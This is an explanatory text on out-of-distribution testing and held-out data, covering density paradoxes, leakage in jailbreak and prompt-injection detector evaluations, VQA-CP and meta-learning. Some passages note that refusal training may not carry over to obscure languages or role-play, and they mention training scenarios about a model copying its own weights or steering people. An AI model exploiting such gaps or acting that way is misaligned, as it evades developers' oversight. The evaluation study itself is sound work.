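### Background and meaning in text

For text, Arora, Huang and He (2021) similarly separate *background shift* from *semantic shift*. For example, if a model has learned to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, restaurant reviews would be a background shift, because the vocabulary and subject change while the two labels still apply. If a model sorts bank customers' messages by type of request, a type that was absent from training would be a semantic shift, even if customers phrased those requests in the usual way.

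Arora and colleagues compared two families of OOD detectors on 14 pairs of English datasets. Calibration methods use the classifier's confidence in its answer, and density methods use a language model's estimate of how probable the text is. Density methods consistently did better than calibration methods on background shift and worse on semantic shift. This makes sense if a new style makes the words less predictable, while a new request in familiar wording mainly confuses the classifier. Both families generally failed on challenge data. They concluded that anyone evaluating a detector should explicitly define what counts as OOD.

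OOD examples also differ in how far they are from the training data. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), which describes a tool for building text classifiers, tests OOD detection at four distances. The closest examples come from classes that share a broader category with the training classes. The next closest come from other categories in the same dataset, followed by examples from a different dataset on another subject. The farthest are computer-generated gibberish. The tests give each distance equal weight, so a single average score would combine gibberish with requests that closely resemble the training data. For a safety team, dangerous requests that resemble ordinary ones are probably more important than gibberish.

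### Far from the training examples, or improbable

An input could count as OOD if it is measurably far from every training example, or if the training distribution makes it improbable. These two criteria can give different answers when data have many dimensions. A small colour photograph has thousands, since each pixel contributes three numbers.

Suppose we draw 1,000 numbers independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and treat them as the coordinates of a single point. The probability density is highest at the origin. But the squared distance from the origin is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1, so it is nearly always close to 1,000, which makes the distance about 31.6. Fewer than one point in 10²⁰ lands within 25 of the origin. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, compare this to a soap bubble, since almost all the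 points lie in a thin shell around an empty centre.

Distance to the training examples is just as misleading here. Two independent points are typically about 44.7 (√2,000) apart. With a million training points, a fresh point from the same distribution will usually be about 40 from the nearest one. The origin is only about 31.6 from a typical training point. Judged by distance, the fresh point would look more unusual than the origin, even though it is in-distribution and points near the origin almost never occur.

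Zhang and Wischik use this to explain a result that had puzzled researchers. Nalisnick and colleagues had trained a model to estimate probability density on CIFAR-10's pictures of everyday objects, then applied it to SVHN's photographs of house numbers. The model assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to new pictures from CIFAR-10. In Zhang and Wischik's simplest example, the training data come from a bell curve with variance 1, and the OOD data come from a much narrower one with the same centre. The OOD points fall near the peak, so they get a higher average density than the training data, even if the model has learned the training distribution perfectly.

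Zhang and Wischik recommend comparing two densities instead, using the likelihood ratio

LR(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

If a share α of all inputs comes from the other source, the probability that a particular x does is

1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α × LR(x)))

If 1% of inputs come from the other source and x is 50 times as probable there as under the training distribution, the probability that x came from the other source is about 34%. Calculating this requires specifying the other source and estimating how common it is. In practice nobody knows p_out, so researchers substitute something else, such as another collection of images. Whether a single input counts as "OOD" therefore depends on both the training data and what they chose to contrast with it.

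### Several reference distributions in one language model

An image classifier trained from scratch on one dataset at least has an obvious reference distribution. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, propose a definition for models that go through several stages of training. An input x is OOD with respect to stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for example if

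p_k(x) < τ_k

where τ_k is a threshold for that stage. Their example is a programming request in an unusual format. Pretraining may have included plenty of similar material, while supervised fine-tuning had no instructions in that format. If the model fails, it probably has the knowledge but has not learned to follow that sort of instruction, and the remedy is different from the one for missing knowledge.

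The same mismatch can make a model unsafe. A model may have learned enough in pretraining to understand and answer a request for dangerous information in an obscure language or an odd role-play. If post-training never rewarded refusals in that form, the model's tendency to refuse may not carry over, even though its ability to answer does. Calling the request just "in-distribution" or "OOD" would hide this difference between pretraining and post-training.

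Wang and colleagues call an input OOD for the whole model if it is OOD for any stage relevant to the task. Researchers must still choose the threshold and the relevant stages, and a broad enough choice would make almost any input OOD. Requests in deployment form another distribution. Nobody can list them all in advance, and a single request can be new in several ways at once, as when a doctor asks about a new drug for an unfamiliar group of patients.

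Outsiders often can't check how test data compare with a model's pretraining data. Wang and colleagues call a distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset are available, and unobservable if there is no sample at all. They write that pretraining data frequently fall into the last two groups, especially for proprietary models. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detection, lists secret training data among the obstacles to applying its method to large language models. It adds that training in several phases makes it ambiguous what counts as in-distribution. Even with full access, the comparison would be hard. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that web-scale training data are so varied that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution has become blurry.

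Some researchers therefore build a small setting that they fully control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) studies a language model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories generated by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors. The researchers then introduced one error into each of a chosen percentage of the words, without changing the words' length. The model read text one character at a time, so an error could not also change how a word was split into pieces. The researchers could be confident that the errors were new to this model, and could adjust how many it saw. A model trained on the web has seen many typing errors, so the same test would not be OOD relative to its pretraining data.

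*OODBench* (2026) uses pictures with unusual content, such as objects that are not the main subject, to test models that handle both images and text. Because the training data of closed models are secret, the researchers first estimated how much the training data of open models overlapped in meaning with a set of such pictures. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open models had an overlap of no more than 5%. This is useful evidence about open models, but extending it to closed ones requires assuming that their developers collected broadly similar data. A company with a much larger private collection could be an exception.

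### Distance and direction

Even if we knew all the training data, a yes-or-no label for whether a test case is out-of-distribution would be too coarse. In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd (2026) draws on years in a laboratory that trained neural networks to recognize objects, and compares the training data to an island. Test cases may lie inland, in a lake, in a bay or out at sea.

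| Forks in training | Fork in the test | Place on the map |
|---|---|---|
| several designs, from many angles | the same forks, from angles kept out of training | inland |
| several designs, from many angles | a new fork of similar design, from familiar angles | near the shore |
| three and five tines | four tines | a lake |
| three to five tines | two or six tines | a bay |
| ordinary forks | a two-tined wooden fork, seen from new angles in new light | the open sea |

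Distance from the training data isn't enough to describe how a test case differs from it. Suppose a network is trained on forks with up to five tines, but none with four. A four-tined fork and a six-tined fork are each one tine away from the nearest training example, but the four-tined fork falls within the range of familiar cases and the six-tined fork falls outside it. Herd expects networks to get cases outside the range wrong quite often, and notes that people might also wonder whether a six-tined object is really a fork. In that case, the developers have to decide on the right answer before they can test for it.

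Some differences from the training data hardly affect a model's output. A bright pattern on a fork's handle would change many pixels, but it wouldn't affect a network that detected only tines and a handle. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* treats a similar situation mathematically, with pairs of distributions that overlap on some features and may be arbitrarily far apart on others. Whether a model generalizes from one to the other then depends on which features it uses.

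Test data can also combine familiar features in new ways. A classifier that had seen many cows and many beaches, but never together, could be misled by the cow on a beach in Arjovsky's thought experiment. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a taxonomy in which this is a *correlation shift*, because an association in the training data no longer holds. In a *diversity shift*, by contrast, the test inputs come from a region that training did not cover. The wooden fork in strange light from the fork example would be a diversity shift. If every training photograph of a fork had a plate in it and the test photographs had none, that would be a correlation shift.

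Herd applies the map to *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to act on the goals its developers intend. In Herd's view, most current evaluations sit near the edge of the island, technically OOD but not by much. Training a model as a chatbot and hoping its good behaviour extends to running the world would be far out at sea. The analogy, which Herd admits is loose, gives no way to measure how far out a particular decision lies. But it does show that success with a new fork of similar design is poor evidence about the wooden one, even though both tests can carry the same label.

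### Bringing deployment inside the training data

A developer who mainly wants a safe product may have little reason to keep any test out-of-distribution. If people will use the assistant for legal questions, the developer can train it on legal questions. Herd argues for using this kind of targeted training much more aggressively for alignment, with scenarios that include high-stakes decisions. In one, a user argues that the model should help copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) out of the developer's control. In another, the model realizes that it could steer the people around it toward a world it would like better. Developers would then give the model direct feedback on such decisions instead of hoping that good behaviour on small tasks extends to them.

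Work in robotics gives the general idea some support. Herd cites the 2016 project CAD2RL, which trained a system to fly in simulated rooms with widely varying wall colours, textures, lighting and furniture. According to Herd, this variety dramatically improved the transfer from simulation to real flight. The developers only had to vary the things that should make no difference, without reproducing the real rooms exactly.

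Broad training also gives a safety claim stronger statistical support. If the company trains on legal chats and tests on a random sample of new ones, it no longer needs to assume anything about how honesty carries over from medicine. For someone relying on the assistant for legal questions, this is better than an impressive OOD result.

Herd discusses several limits of this approach. Training is expensive, so examples of rare high-stakes decisions would be sparse, and nobody knows how much they would help. They could also backfire. If most of a model's training rewards power-seeking and a final step teaches it to conclude that it would never seek power, a model that reasons well might decide that the final step was mistaken, leaving developers with false confidence. And as Wang and colleagues note, nobody can list every situation in advance, so some situations in deployment will always fall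 outside the training data.

Broad training changes what a later test can show. Once a developer has trained a model on scenarios about copying its own weights, a test on such scenarios can no longer show whether caution learned from ordinary chats extends to a decision the model has never practised. The developer would need other scenarios to find out how the model handles decisions that training left out.

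## What held-out data is held out from

To test a model on something it has never practised, developers have to keep that thing out of training. The term "held-out" means that they kept something out, but it doesn't specify what. They may have kept out single examples, a whole dataset, a type of task, a subject area or the grader that scores the answers. Even test data kept out of training can shape the model if developers look at test scores while deciding how to build it.

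The company with the medical chats could hold out any of these.

| Held out | What the company does | What training and test can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Items | tests on 1,000 chats picked at random from its own collection | patients, writing style, format, method of collection |
| A dataset | tests on medical chats that another clinic collected | subject and task |
| A task | trains on answering questions, tests on summarizing records | subject and writing style |
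| A domain | tests on legal chats | task and format |
| The grader | has a different model score the test answers | grading instructions and test prompts |
| The developers' choices | fixes the model and all its settings before anyone sees a test score | everything else |

Data held out in one way may not be held out in another. A company could test on legal chats from an outside source and still choose its final model based on the results.

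Holding out items is a weak test of generalization when a dataset is repetitive. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In one released set of attacks, the prompts all make the same underlying request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. A random split would put nearly identical prompts in the training and test sets, so the researchers built a version with 850 different requests.

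### Detecting malicious prompts from a new source

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much it matters whether developers hold out items or whole datasets. The task was to detect malicious prompts, including jailbreaks, plain requests for harmful content, and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page, hoping an AI system will obey them). Fomin combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two of the datasets for most tests, which left 17.

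The detector was a *linear probe*. When a language model (Llama-3.1-8B in the main experiment) processes a prompt, its last layer outputs 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training adjusts the weights so that malicious prompts score higher than benign ones.

Fomin tested the probe in three ways:

- *Fivefold cross-validation* splits all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test.
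- *Held-out test sets* came with six of the datasets. The probe trained on other items from the same six.
- *Leave-one-dataset-out* trains on every dataset but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

The measure was *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots the share of malicious prompts caught against the share of benign prompts wrongly flagged at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

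The probe's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on the held-out test sets, but 0.912 when Fomin left out whole datasets. A benign prompt outscored a malicious one in about 1 pair in 250 in cross-validation, and in about 1 pair in 11 on datasets the probe had never trained on. A paper could accurately describe any of the three results as performance on held-out data.

Three other language models showed gaps at least nearly as large.

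| Language model under the probe | Cross-validation AUC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUC | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

The averages combine very different results on individual datasets. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, the Llama probe's accuracy was 99.5% on the official test set and 79.4% when Mosscap was absent from training. Leaving out SafeGuard lowered accuracy on that dataset only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of software tools, but the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none of them. These differences were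 not apparent from the cross-validation scores of 0.996 and 0.998.

### How a classifier learns where its data came from

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. In these eleven, any feature that identifies the dataset also reveals the correct label. Every Mosscap prompt, for example, comes with the same instructions to protect the same password. A probe that detects those instructions can label all of Mosscap correctly without learning what an attempt to steal a password looks like. This shortcut also works on new Mosscap prompts because they contain the same instructions.

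The Enron emails, which are all benign, may show the reverse problem. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when its training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it did not. Without Enron, the only emails left in training come from LLMail and BIPIA, which consist almost entirely of attacks, so the probe may learn to flag emails in general.

To check how recognizable the sources were, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same inputs as the probe, and 96.6% using the model's internal representation broken down into simpler features. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

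Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) show more directly how a model can use such marks in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Simply ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the two systems together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. So part of the combined score came from telling the hospitals apart, which a network could do for more than 99.9% of their images. On X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, the AUC was 0.815.

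Zech and colleagues then varied the cause by making pneumonia equally common at both hospitals in some training sets and ten times as common at one of them in others. Training with the tenfold difference raised the score on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

People may not notice the cues that a model uses. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to tell which of three large web collections an image came from, and it was right for 84.7% of held-out images. Twenty people averaged 45.4% on the same task, where guessing gives 33%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, trace much of the network's success to image resolution. The original image sizes differ between collections, and resizing the images to a common size leaves faint traces. Looking through prompts or images is therefore a poor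 way to rule out such a shortcut.

### What the gap in the prompt study can support

Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the whole gap. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the model's representation that best identified the datasets. Accuracy on new datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, with a rise of 21.4 on LLMail and a fall of 34.4 on InjecAgent. If these directions had carried only information about the source, accuracy should have risen or stayed the same, so some of what identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify an attack. None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried gained more than 0.7 points.

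A left-out dataset may also contain attacks that the remaining datasets don't prepare the probe for. Accuracy on plain harmful requests was 71.1% when Fomin left out one of the two datasets of such requests, and 44.6% when both were left out. The probe had evidently learned something from one dataset that applied to the other. The score on familiar sources doesn't predict the drop, whether it comes from losing shortcuts or from lacking relevant training data.

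The AUC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. A score of 0.6 may mean different things in different probes, which could lower the pooled figure. Pooling can't fully explain the shortfall from a perfect AUC of 1, because the AUC still ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 within single datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Fomin's confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 treats each prompt as an observation, but anyone predicting performance on a new dataset has a sample of 17 datasets, on which accuracy ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%.

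Other detector evaluations also use data from outside the training sources. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes the Gate AI evaluation, which leaves out whole datasets to measure whether a threshold for flagging prompts still works on a new source. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) found that the best detector changed from one outside test set to another, so a ranking based on a single left-out dataset may also be misleading.

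*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector of attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the omitted family, with no false alarms. This is good evidence that it can handle attack families it hasn't trained on. But the benign prompts in training and test came from one pool, so a detector that learned to recognize that pool and flagged everything else could get the same score. A test with benign prompts from elsewhere would be more informative.

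### Picking a winner with the test set

Developers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and keep one. If they choose it by test score, the bias Seldin warns of can be several points.

Suppose that 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the developers test each on the same 1,000 items. Luck moves each measured score by a typical amount (one standard deviation) of

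√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.26 points

If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value. With 1,000 test items, the developers would report about 82.4% for a model that is right 80% of the time. With 100 items, they would report about 87.5%. Versions of one model usually share many mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation is half as large, or about 1.2 points with 1,000 items.

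The same thing can happen on public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranked models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and it let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best. In a simulation, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that testing 10 versions raised the top score by about 100 Arena points. Its experiments on the real leaderboard confirmed that a company could gain from submitting several versions, even identical ones.

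This kind of inflation disappears on a fresh sample from the same test distribution. With an OOD test, selection can also favour settings that suit one particular shift. The resulting improvement is real and will persist on new items from the same source, but it may vanish under any other shift.

### VQA-CP and the inverted answers

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found this in research on visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture. In the standard dataset, VQA v2, people's questions follow patterns. The answer to "Is there a ... in the image?" is usually yes, so a model can often answer without looking at the picture. VQA-CP ("changing priors") was meant to penalize such guessing. Its creators grouped the same questions by their opening words and their answer, then assigned whole groups at random to training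 or test, so an answer that is common for a type of question in training tends to be rare in the test.

Teney and colleagues identified three practices that defeated the purpose of the test. One was that most methods relied, deliberately or not, on knowing how the split was made. Suppose 90% of the answers to one type of question are "yes" in training, but only 10% are "yes" in the test. A program that ignores the picture and guesses "no" 90% of the time will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of test questions. It would be right on only 18% of new questions whose answers had the same proportions as the training data.

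They built such a program, which looks only at a question's opening words and guesses at random, with the training proportions inverted. It got 83.3% of the yes-or-no questions right on the OOD test set, while the best published method in their comparison got 72.8%. It also did better on questions with numerical answers, by 49.3% to 31.1%. It scored almost zero on all other questions, because they have too many possible answers for this to work.

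Almost all the methods also used the OOD test set for model selection, because VQA-CP had no official validation set (a separate set for choosing between versions of a model). Researchers usually measured in-domain performance only after retraining the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced, so they reported results from two different models as if they came from one.

Teney and colleagues added a simple penalty to an ordinary model and so showed what these habits conceal. During training, they paired questions with random pictures and penalized the model when it still gave the right answer, since nothing in the picture supported that answer.

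| Strength of the penalty | OOD test | In-domain, same model | In-domain, after retraining on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 64.7% | 59.9% |
| 5 | 51.2% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| 12 | 55.4% | 54.2% | 57.2% |

A researcher who chose the penalty strength by OOD test score would pick 12 and could report beating 52.0%, the best published result in the comparison. The same model lost 10.5 points on in-domain questions, but the usual check after retraining shows a loss of only 2.7. Nearly all the OOD gain came from yes-or-no and number questions. On the other questions, where guessing doesn't help, the model scored 44.2%, against 44.0% with no penalty. A strength of 5 scored 46.0% on those questions, which may be a real improvement, although Teney and colleagues chose that setting by its test score too.

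They still consider VQA-CP useful, and recommend focusing on the questions that are hard to guess. They also recommend setting aside 8,000 training examples so that researchers can test a single model both in-domain and out-of-distribution.

### Choosing a model without the test data

It is hard to choose a method's settings without ever using the OOD test set, because ordinary validation data can't show which settings will survive a shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that every way of choosing settings assumes something about the test data, so a method for OOD generalization is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose them. Choosing on validation data from the training domains assumes the test data will be similar. Leaving out one training domain at a time assumes the training and test domains come from a common source of domains.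 They don't consider choosing on the test domain a valid way to benchmark, and when they report such results for comparison, they label them and limit each method to 20 evaluations on the test domain.

The choice of data used to select settings can decide whether a method appears to work. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the gains from special methods on Colored MNIST, a set of tinted digits with misleading colours, disappeared when settings were not selected on the test domain. The clinical paper's own experiments include a separate domain used only for choosing settings. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends several test domains, because one group of settings is less likely to suit them all by chance.

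Even Fomin's results involve some selection, because for the three models other than Llama, Fomin picked the layer with the best leave-one-dataset-out accuracy. Those AUCs may therefore be slightly too high and the true gaps slightly larger. For Llama, Fomin reported the last layer by default, at 81.8% accuracy. Another layer reached 82.3%, and the worst layer tried reached 71.6%.

Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) took more care in *DRIFT* to keep test data out of their design choices. Their detector uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether it will answer a factual question correctly. In their main experiments, they used the best layer for each model and dataset. For the OOD tests, where they trained on one dataset and tested on others, they used layer 19 throughout, because tuning the layer on the target dataset "would violate the out-of-distribution setting".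 Most AUCs between datasets were still 0.72 to 0.88 from the question alone, and 0.75 to 0.93 with the answer included. But a separate search over layers had found a peak around layer 20 on WebQuestions, one of the four datasets in the OOD tests. If that search influenced the choice of layer 19, the choice was not fully independent of the test data.

### A new grader for the same tasks

A model trained on another model's scores can learn to produce whatever that grader scores highly. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, guarded against this by holding out the grader used for evaluation. The study used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 simulated tasks such as updating a patient's medication or freeing up disk space. Two models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, each scored recorded attempts from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut trained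 agents to prefer the attempts that one grader had scored higher, then had the other grader score the agents on 72 tasks kept out of training.

The agents became much safer, and on average 84% of the improvement remained after a second round of training for helpfulness alone. A different model did the final scoring, so the agents are unlikely to have succeeded just by learning one grader's quirks. But both graders used the same written instructions and the same list of possible risks for each task, so both could miss a danger that the list left out. All the tasks came from one benchmark, so the study tests the agents on new tasks with a new grader, but not in a new kind of environment.

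Bhatnagar and colleagues took a different precaution. They tested on other datasets with a fixed layer, but they used GPT-4o to judge which answers were correct in both training and test. Either study could have taken both precautions.

When the same people design a program and its test, their assumptions can affect the results even if the two share no data or grader. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares programs that judge whether a jailbreak succeeded. Each of its two test sets came from researchers who had also proposed one of the programs. The programs hadn't trained on those sets, but the researchers may have built the same idea of "success" into their program and their test set. The paper therefore gives more weight to results that hold on both test sets.

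### When new items from the same source are enough

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that held-out data should differ from the training data in the same way that the data in real use will. They imagine diagnosing Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. If ten recordings of each person are split at random between training and test data, a program can recognize everyone by their speed and be right every time. On new people, it would be right about half the time. If doctors want to diagnose new patients, the test must use people who are not in the training data. If they want to predict how a known patient will be doing next month, the test should use later recordings of the same patient.

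A detector that will keep screening the same source should be tested on new items from that source. If a company trains a detector on its customers' messages and will use it only on those customers, it should test on their later messages. Keeping all of those customers' messages out of training would discard the most relevant data and could make the detector look worse than it will be in use.

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) warns against routinely leaving out whole groups. In Little's view, a model may fail on a left-out person because training lacked an essential part of the pattern. Leaving out whole people may reveal a shortcut, but it doesn't remove the shortcut from the model. It can also miss one. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, leaving out one person at a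 time won't reveal that a model is diagnosing by age.

The source of a safety filter's inputs can change, because attackers whose prompts are blocked will try others. Fomin notes that leave-one-dataset-out evaluation doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt, and recommends pairing it with tests in which people try to get past the detector.

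## Meta-learning and new tasks drawn from a familiar set

Developers hold out a whole task to test whether a model can do something it never practised. This is the standard test in meta-learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning to learn. Meta-learning papers report success on "unseen tasks", which are new to the model but usually come from the same source as the training tasks. The test is then in-distribution at the level of tasks.

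### Two loops

An ordinary classifier learns from single examples, such as photographs. In meta-learning, each training example is itself a small learning problem. The best-known method is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It works like this:

1. The researchers choose a *task distribution*, the source from which they draw tasks. Each task has a few labelled examples to learn from and some others for checking the result.
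2. The *inner loop* adapts the model to one task. It starts from shared parameters θ and takes a small step that lowers the loss L on the task's examples: θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where α sets the size of the step.
3. The *outer loop* repeats this for many tasks and adjusts the starting point θ, so that the error after adaptation is low on each task's other examples.
4. For the final test, the researchers draw new tasks from the same distribution, run the inner loop on each, and measure the error.

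Finn and colleagues demonstrated the method on sine waves. Each task was a wave with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5.0 and a phase (a sideways shift) between 0 and π. The model received 5, 10 or 20 points on a new wave and had to predict the rest. Even when all the points lay in one half of the input range, it could predict the other half, so it had learned what sine waves look like.

Fitting one network to all the waves at once doesn't achieve this. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) uses a version of the problem with phases all the way around the circle, so the waves average to zero everywhere, and a network fitted to all of them would predict that average. A network trained with MAML also predicts roughly zero before it receives any points, but a few steps of the inner loop change that prediction into the right wave.

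Because amplitude and phase can take any value in their ranges, the chance of drawing exactly the same wave twice is zero. Every test wave is therefore new but still typical of the training distribution.

### A new wave inside the range and one outside it

A simpler version shows what this does to the numbers. Suppose the waves differ only in amplitude, spread evenly from 0.1 to 5.0, and the model is a single number θ, its guess at the amplitude. Each task supplies one measurement y, taken at the wave's peak, which equals the true amplitude plus random noise with a variance of 2. With the loss (θ − y)² and α = 0.25, the inner loop moves the guess halfway to the measurement:

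θ′ = θ − 0.25 × 2(θ − y) = (θ + y) / 2

The outer loop finds the best starting guess, the average amplitude of 2.55. Moving halfway from that guess to the measurement is also the best fixed rule here, because the amplitudes have a variance of about 2 and the measurement is no more informative than the starting guess.

If a wave that was not in the model's training data has amplitude 3.7 and the measurement is 4.2, the adapted guess is about 3.4, which is closer to the truth than the measurement. If the amplitude is 10 and the measurement is 10.5, the adapted guess is about 6.5, which is much further from the truth than the measurement.

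| New wave | Average squared error after adaptation | Average squared error of the measurement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude from the training range | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Amplitude 10 | 14.4 | 2.0 |

Training on familiar waves halves the model's error on new waves from the same range, but multiplies it by seven on waves of amplitude 10, outside that range. A paper that tested only waves from the training range could truthfully report that the model learns unseen tasks quickly. *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning* (2020) reports that earlier sine-wave studies used the same distribution for training and testing. Its own experiment used different distributions to better measure generalization to novel tasks.

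Image tests are a little stricter. In a 20-way one-shot task, the model gets one labelled example of each of 20 classes and must sort new images into them. Finn and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. They picked 1,200 characters at random for training and tested on the rest. MAML was right 95.8% of the time. But they split the characters without regard to alphabet, so a test character could come from an alphabet whose other letters the model had trained on. The result is good evidence about new characters from this collection, but weaker evidence about other kinds of images, such as photographs of street signs.

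### Solving the training tasks without learning to adapt

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) found in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* that a model can also do well on its training tasks without using the examples that come with them, if the input alone is enough to determine the answer.

Developers of image tests usually prevent memorization by shuffling the labels between tasks. A character might be class 3 in one task and class 17 in the next, so the model has to use the examples to determine its number. Yin and colleagues removed the shuffling and gave each training character one permanent number, so the network could memorize the numbers and ignore the examples. As a remedy, they tried penalizing the information stored in the parts of the network that the inner loop doesn't change.

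| Test | Method | Training tasks, before any adaptation | New tasks, after adaptation | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way one-shot | MAML | 99.2% | 7.8% | 5% |
| Omniglot, 20-way one-shot | MAML with the penalty | 5.0% | 83.3% | 5% |
| MiniImagenet, 5-way one-shot | MAML | 99.4% | 26.3% | 20% |
| MiniImagenet, 5-way one-shot | MAML with the penalty | 20.0% | 43.6% | 20% |

Ordinary MAML solved the training tasks almost perfectly before it had seen any examples from them, but barely beat chance on new characters. With the penalty, it did no better than chance until it used the examples, and it adapted well to new characters. The penalty was less impressive on MiniImagenet, a set of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, where simply matching each picture to the most similar example scored 41.1%.

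Yin and colleagues use "zero-shot" to describe a failure in which the model memorizes its training tasks and performs them without using the examples, whereas in a language model paper the term would be praise.

Testing on held-out items would not have revealed the problem, because a memorizing model may do well on new drawings of familiar characters and fails only when the characters are new. Training error can also mislead. In another experiment, networks had to estimate how far an object had been rotated from its standard position. For a new object, they could work this out only from the examples. The runs that ended in memorization had lower training error than the runs in which networks learned to use the examples.

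Shuffling isn't always possible. Yin and colleagues imagine a system that suggests prescriptions, with each patient as a separate task. Nobody can shuffle which drug suits which symptom, so the system could memorize the training patients and ignore medical histories. It would make excellent suggestions for those patients but adapt poorly to new ones.

### New labels on old features

A model that does use the examples may still learn little from them. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), Raghu et al. asked whether MAML's inner loop substantially changes the network for each task or the network already has the features it needs.

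"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" trained MAML on MiniImagenet in the usual way, then froze every layer except the last at test time, so that the inner loop could change only the layer that assigns labels. That layer has to change because its first output might mean "dog" in one task and "airplane" in another. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. Even when all the layers were free to adapt, the earlier ones hardly changed. The similarity of their representations before and after adaptation was above 0.9, where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.5 for the last layer.

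On this benchmark, learning a new task mostly meant attaching new labels to existing features. This is useful, and the accuracy figures are sound, but it suggests that success depends on whether the existing features suit the new task. They very likely will if all the pictures come from ImageNet.

Researchers have therefore tried tasks from other image collections. *Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Cross-domain Few-shot Classification* (2022) cites a finding by Guo and colleagues that, under such a shift, meta-learning did worse than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the few examples. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that a form of meta-learning helped most on domains close to the training photographs, while plain fine-tuning worked best on distant ones such as chest X-rays. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes work in which BOIL, which changes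 its features for each task, beat MAML across domains, and concludes that reusing features may not be the best strategy for cross-domain tasks.

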